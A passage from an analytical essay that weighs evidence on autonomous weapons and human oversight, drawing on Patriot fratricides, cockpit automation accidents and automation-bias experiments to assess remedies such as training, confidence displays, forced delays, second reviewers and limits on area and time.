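4. Therefore, well-tested autonomy could save lives in some tasks, and rules should treat a human at the trigger as one safeguard among several.

The Uruzgan and Kabul strikes support the claim about human mistakes. Arkin's point that a robot need not fire to save itself is also somewhat persuasive, since the Gettysburg's captain and the Patriot crew that hit the Tornado both fired in self-defence. But a machine guarding a ship has to protect the people on board, so it cannot always wait either.

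The argument is weakest where it infers from human error that machines would do better. CNA's figure is a share of casualties, not an error rate, and there is no comparable public figure for an autonomous weapon in the same conditions. When Army analysts tested Maven against themselves, they recognised tanks more accurately than the software did, though that software is now old. Someone would therefore have to show that each weapon is "well-tested" for each setting.

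Scharre's argument concerns the worst case and CNA's the average, so both can be correct. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a crew mistakenly destroys one friendly aircraft in every 100 engagements. An autonomous battery makes a mistake once in every 500, but each time it destroys ten friendly aircraft before anyone stops it. Over 1,000 engagements, the crew would destroy ten friendly aircraft and the battery 20. If someone could stop the battery after three aircraft each time, it would destroy six. The better choice therefore depends on how often the weapon fails and how quickly people can detect and stop a failure.

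### How far cockpit lessons apply

Much of the cockpit evidence also applies to autonomous weapons because it concerns the job of supervising automation. The Air France co-pilots had not practised manual flying at high altitude, and an operator who almost never overrides a weapon will also be out of practice at doing so. The Asiana crew missed the change to HOLD much as the Patriot officer missed the meaning of "ready". In both cases, a long run of correct results had encouraged trust in the system.

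Modern weapons may make hidden modes more common. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* points out that policy keeps some weapons semi-autonomous in use even though they can work autonomously. Its example is Anduril's Altius drones, which could reportedly carry out a whole mission alone, although an operator makes the final decision to attack. If software settings enforce such a policy, an operator who misunderstands them could give the weapon more autonomy than intended.

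The clearest difference from civil flying is that enemies, unlike hazards such as ice on an airspeed probe, can learn what makes a system fail and exploit it. An enemy who finds that a decoy fools a weapon can use it again the next day. A weapon's good record may therefore stop predicting its performance as soon as an opponent finds a weakness. The directive requires tests against "adaptive adversaries", but testers can try only the tricks they think of.

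Civil aviation also learns from failures more reliably than armed forces do. Safety agencies usually publish their findings, and since 1976 NASA has collected confidential reports of mistakes and near misses from American pilots and others. Armed forces mostly investigate their own weapons and keep the results secret. Iran itself investigated the destruction of Flight 752, although its own forces had fired the missiles.

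Some military AI projects may not collect the data that later crews need to learn from earlier faults. The Government Accountability Office surveyed officials on ten projects, and three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their systems after deployment, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). The sample was small, and some projects were at an early stage.

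Faults in learned software can be harder to trace and fix. Watchkeeper's investigators could find the rule that opened the touchdown window and recommend changing it, but a neural network that learns to recognise vehicles from examples has no single line of code that defines a tank. It may work well in summer and badly in snow, and retraining it on snowy pictures may change its answers in other conditions. If the weapon saved its data, investigators can rerun the software on that data thousands of times, which they cannot do with a pilot.

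### Which remedies have evidence behind them

Training has the most evidence behind it, though its benefits are uneven. In Skitka's experiments, teaching people about automation bias made them less likely to follow wrong advice but no less likely to miss what the machine had missed. The Army's trial of expert-led Patriot training also went well. Neither result shows how long the improvement lasts.

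Some evidence from outside weapons supports showing operators how confident the machine is. John McGuirl and Nadine Sarter reported in 2006 that pilots in a simulator stalled less often in icing when they could see continually updated information on their decision aid's reliability. In a 2020 experiment by Yunfeng Zhang and two colleagues, confidence scores helped people decide when to trust an AI but did not make their final decisions more accurate. A score helps only if it falls when the machine is likely to be wrong. Neural networks can give high scores to wrong identifications of unfamiliar objects, and a good decoy may also receive a high score.

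A forced delay could have saved the Tornado, because the Patriot computer would probably have reclassified its track soon afterwards. The experimental evidence for delays is indirect. Zana Buçinca and her colleagues tested one design that made people wait before seeing the AI's answer, but they reported the reduction in over-reliance for several designs together. Waiting helps when new information is coming or the operator uses the time to check, but against a ballistic missile it may only use up the time available to intercept it. Setting the length of the delay therefore requires judging whether a mistaken shot or a missed interception would be worse.

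The evidence for adding a second reviewer is weaker than the popularity of the idea suggests. Adding a second person made no significant difference in Skitka's experiment, and two Patriot units reinforced each other's mistake before the F/A-18 was lost. A reviewer is more useful with separate information and a direct line to the person firing. Captain Cowan, the lawyer in Kandahar, saw that the Uruzgan vehicles were too far away to be a threat, but he had no such line.

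The case for limiting autonomous weapons by area and time rests mostly on judgement and simple arithmetic. No public experiment has compared these weapons with and without such limits. A weapon that can fire only four missiles in ten minutes before shutting down cannot destroy a fifth target, however badly its software fails. This protection addresses Scharre's worry about repeated errors well because it does not depend on an alert operator.

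Limits on where a weapon may operate do little to improve identification inside the permitted area. The Tornado was approaching its own base, where a Patriot battery would be expected to operate. Targets can also move, as in Just Security's example of a commander who sends drones after a particular group of tanks that scatters before the drones arrive. A boundary around the original area would keep the drones from searching further away, but it would not help them identify whether a tank inside it belonged to that group.
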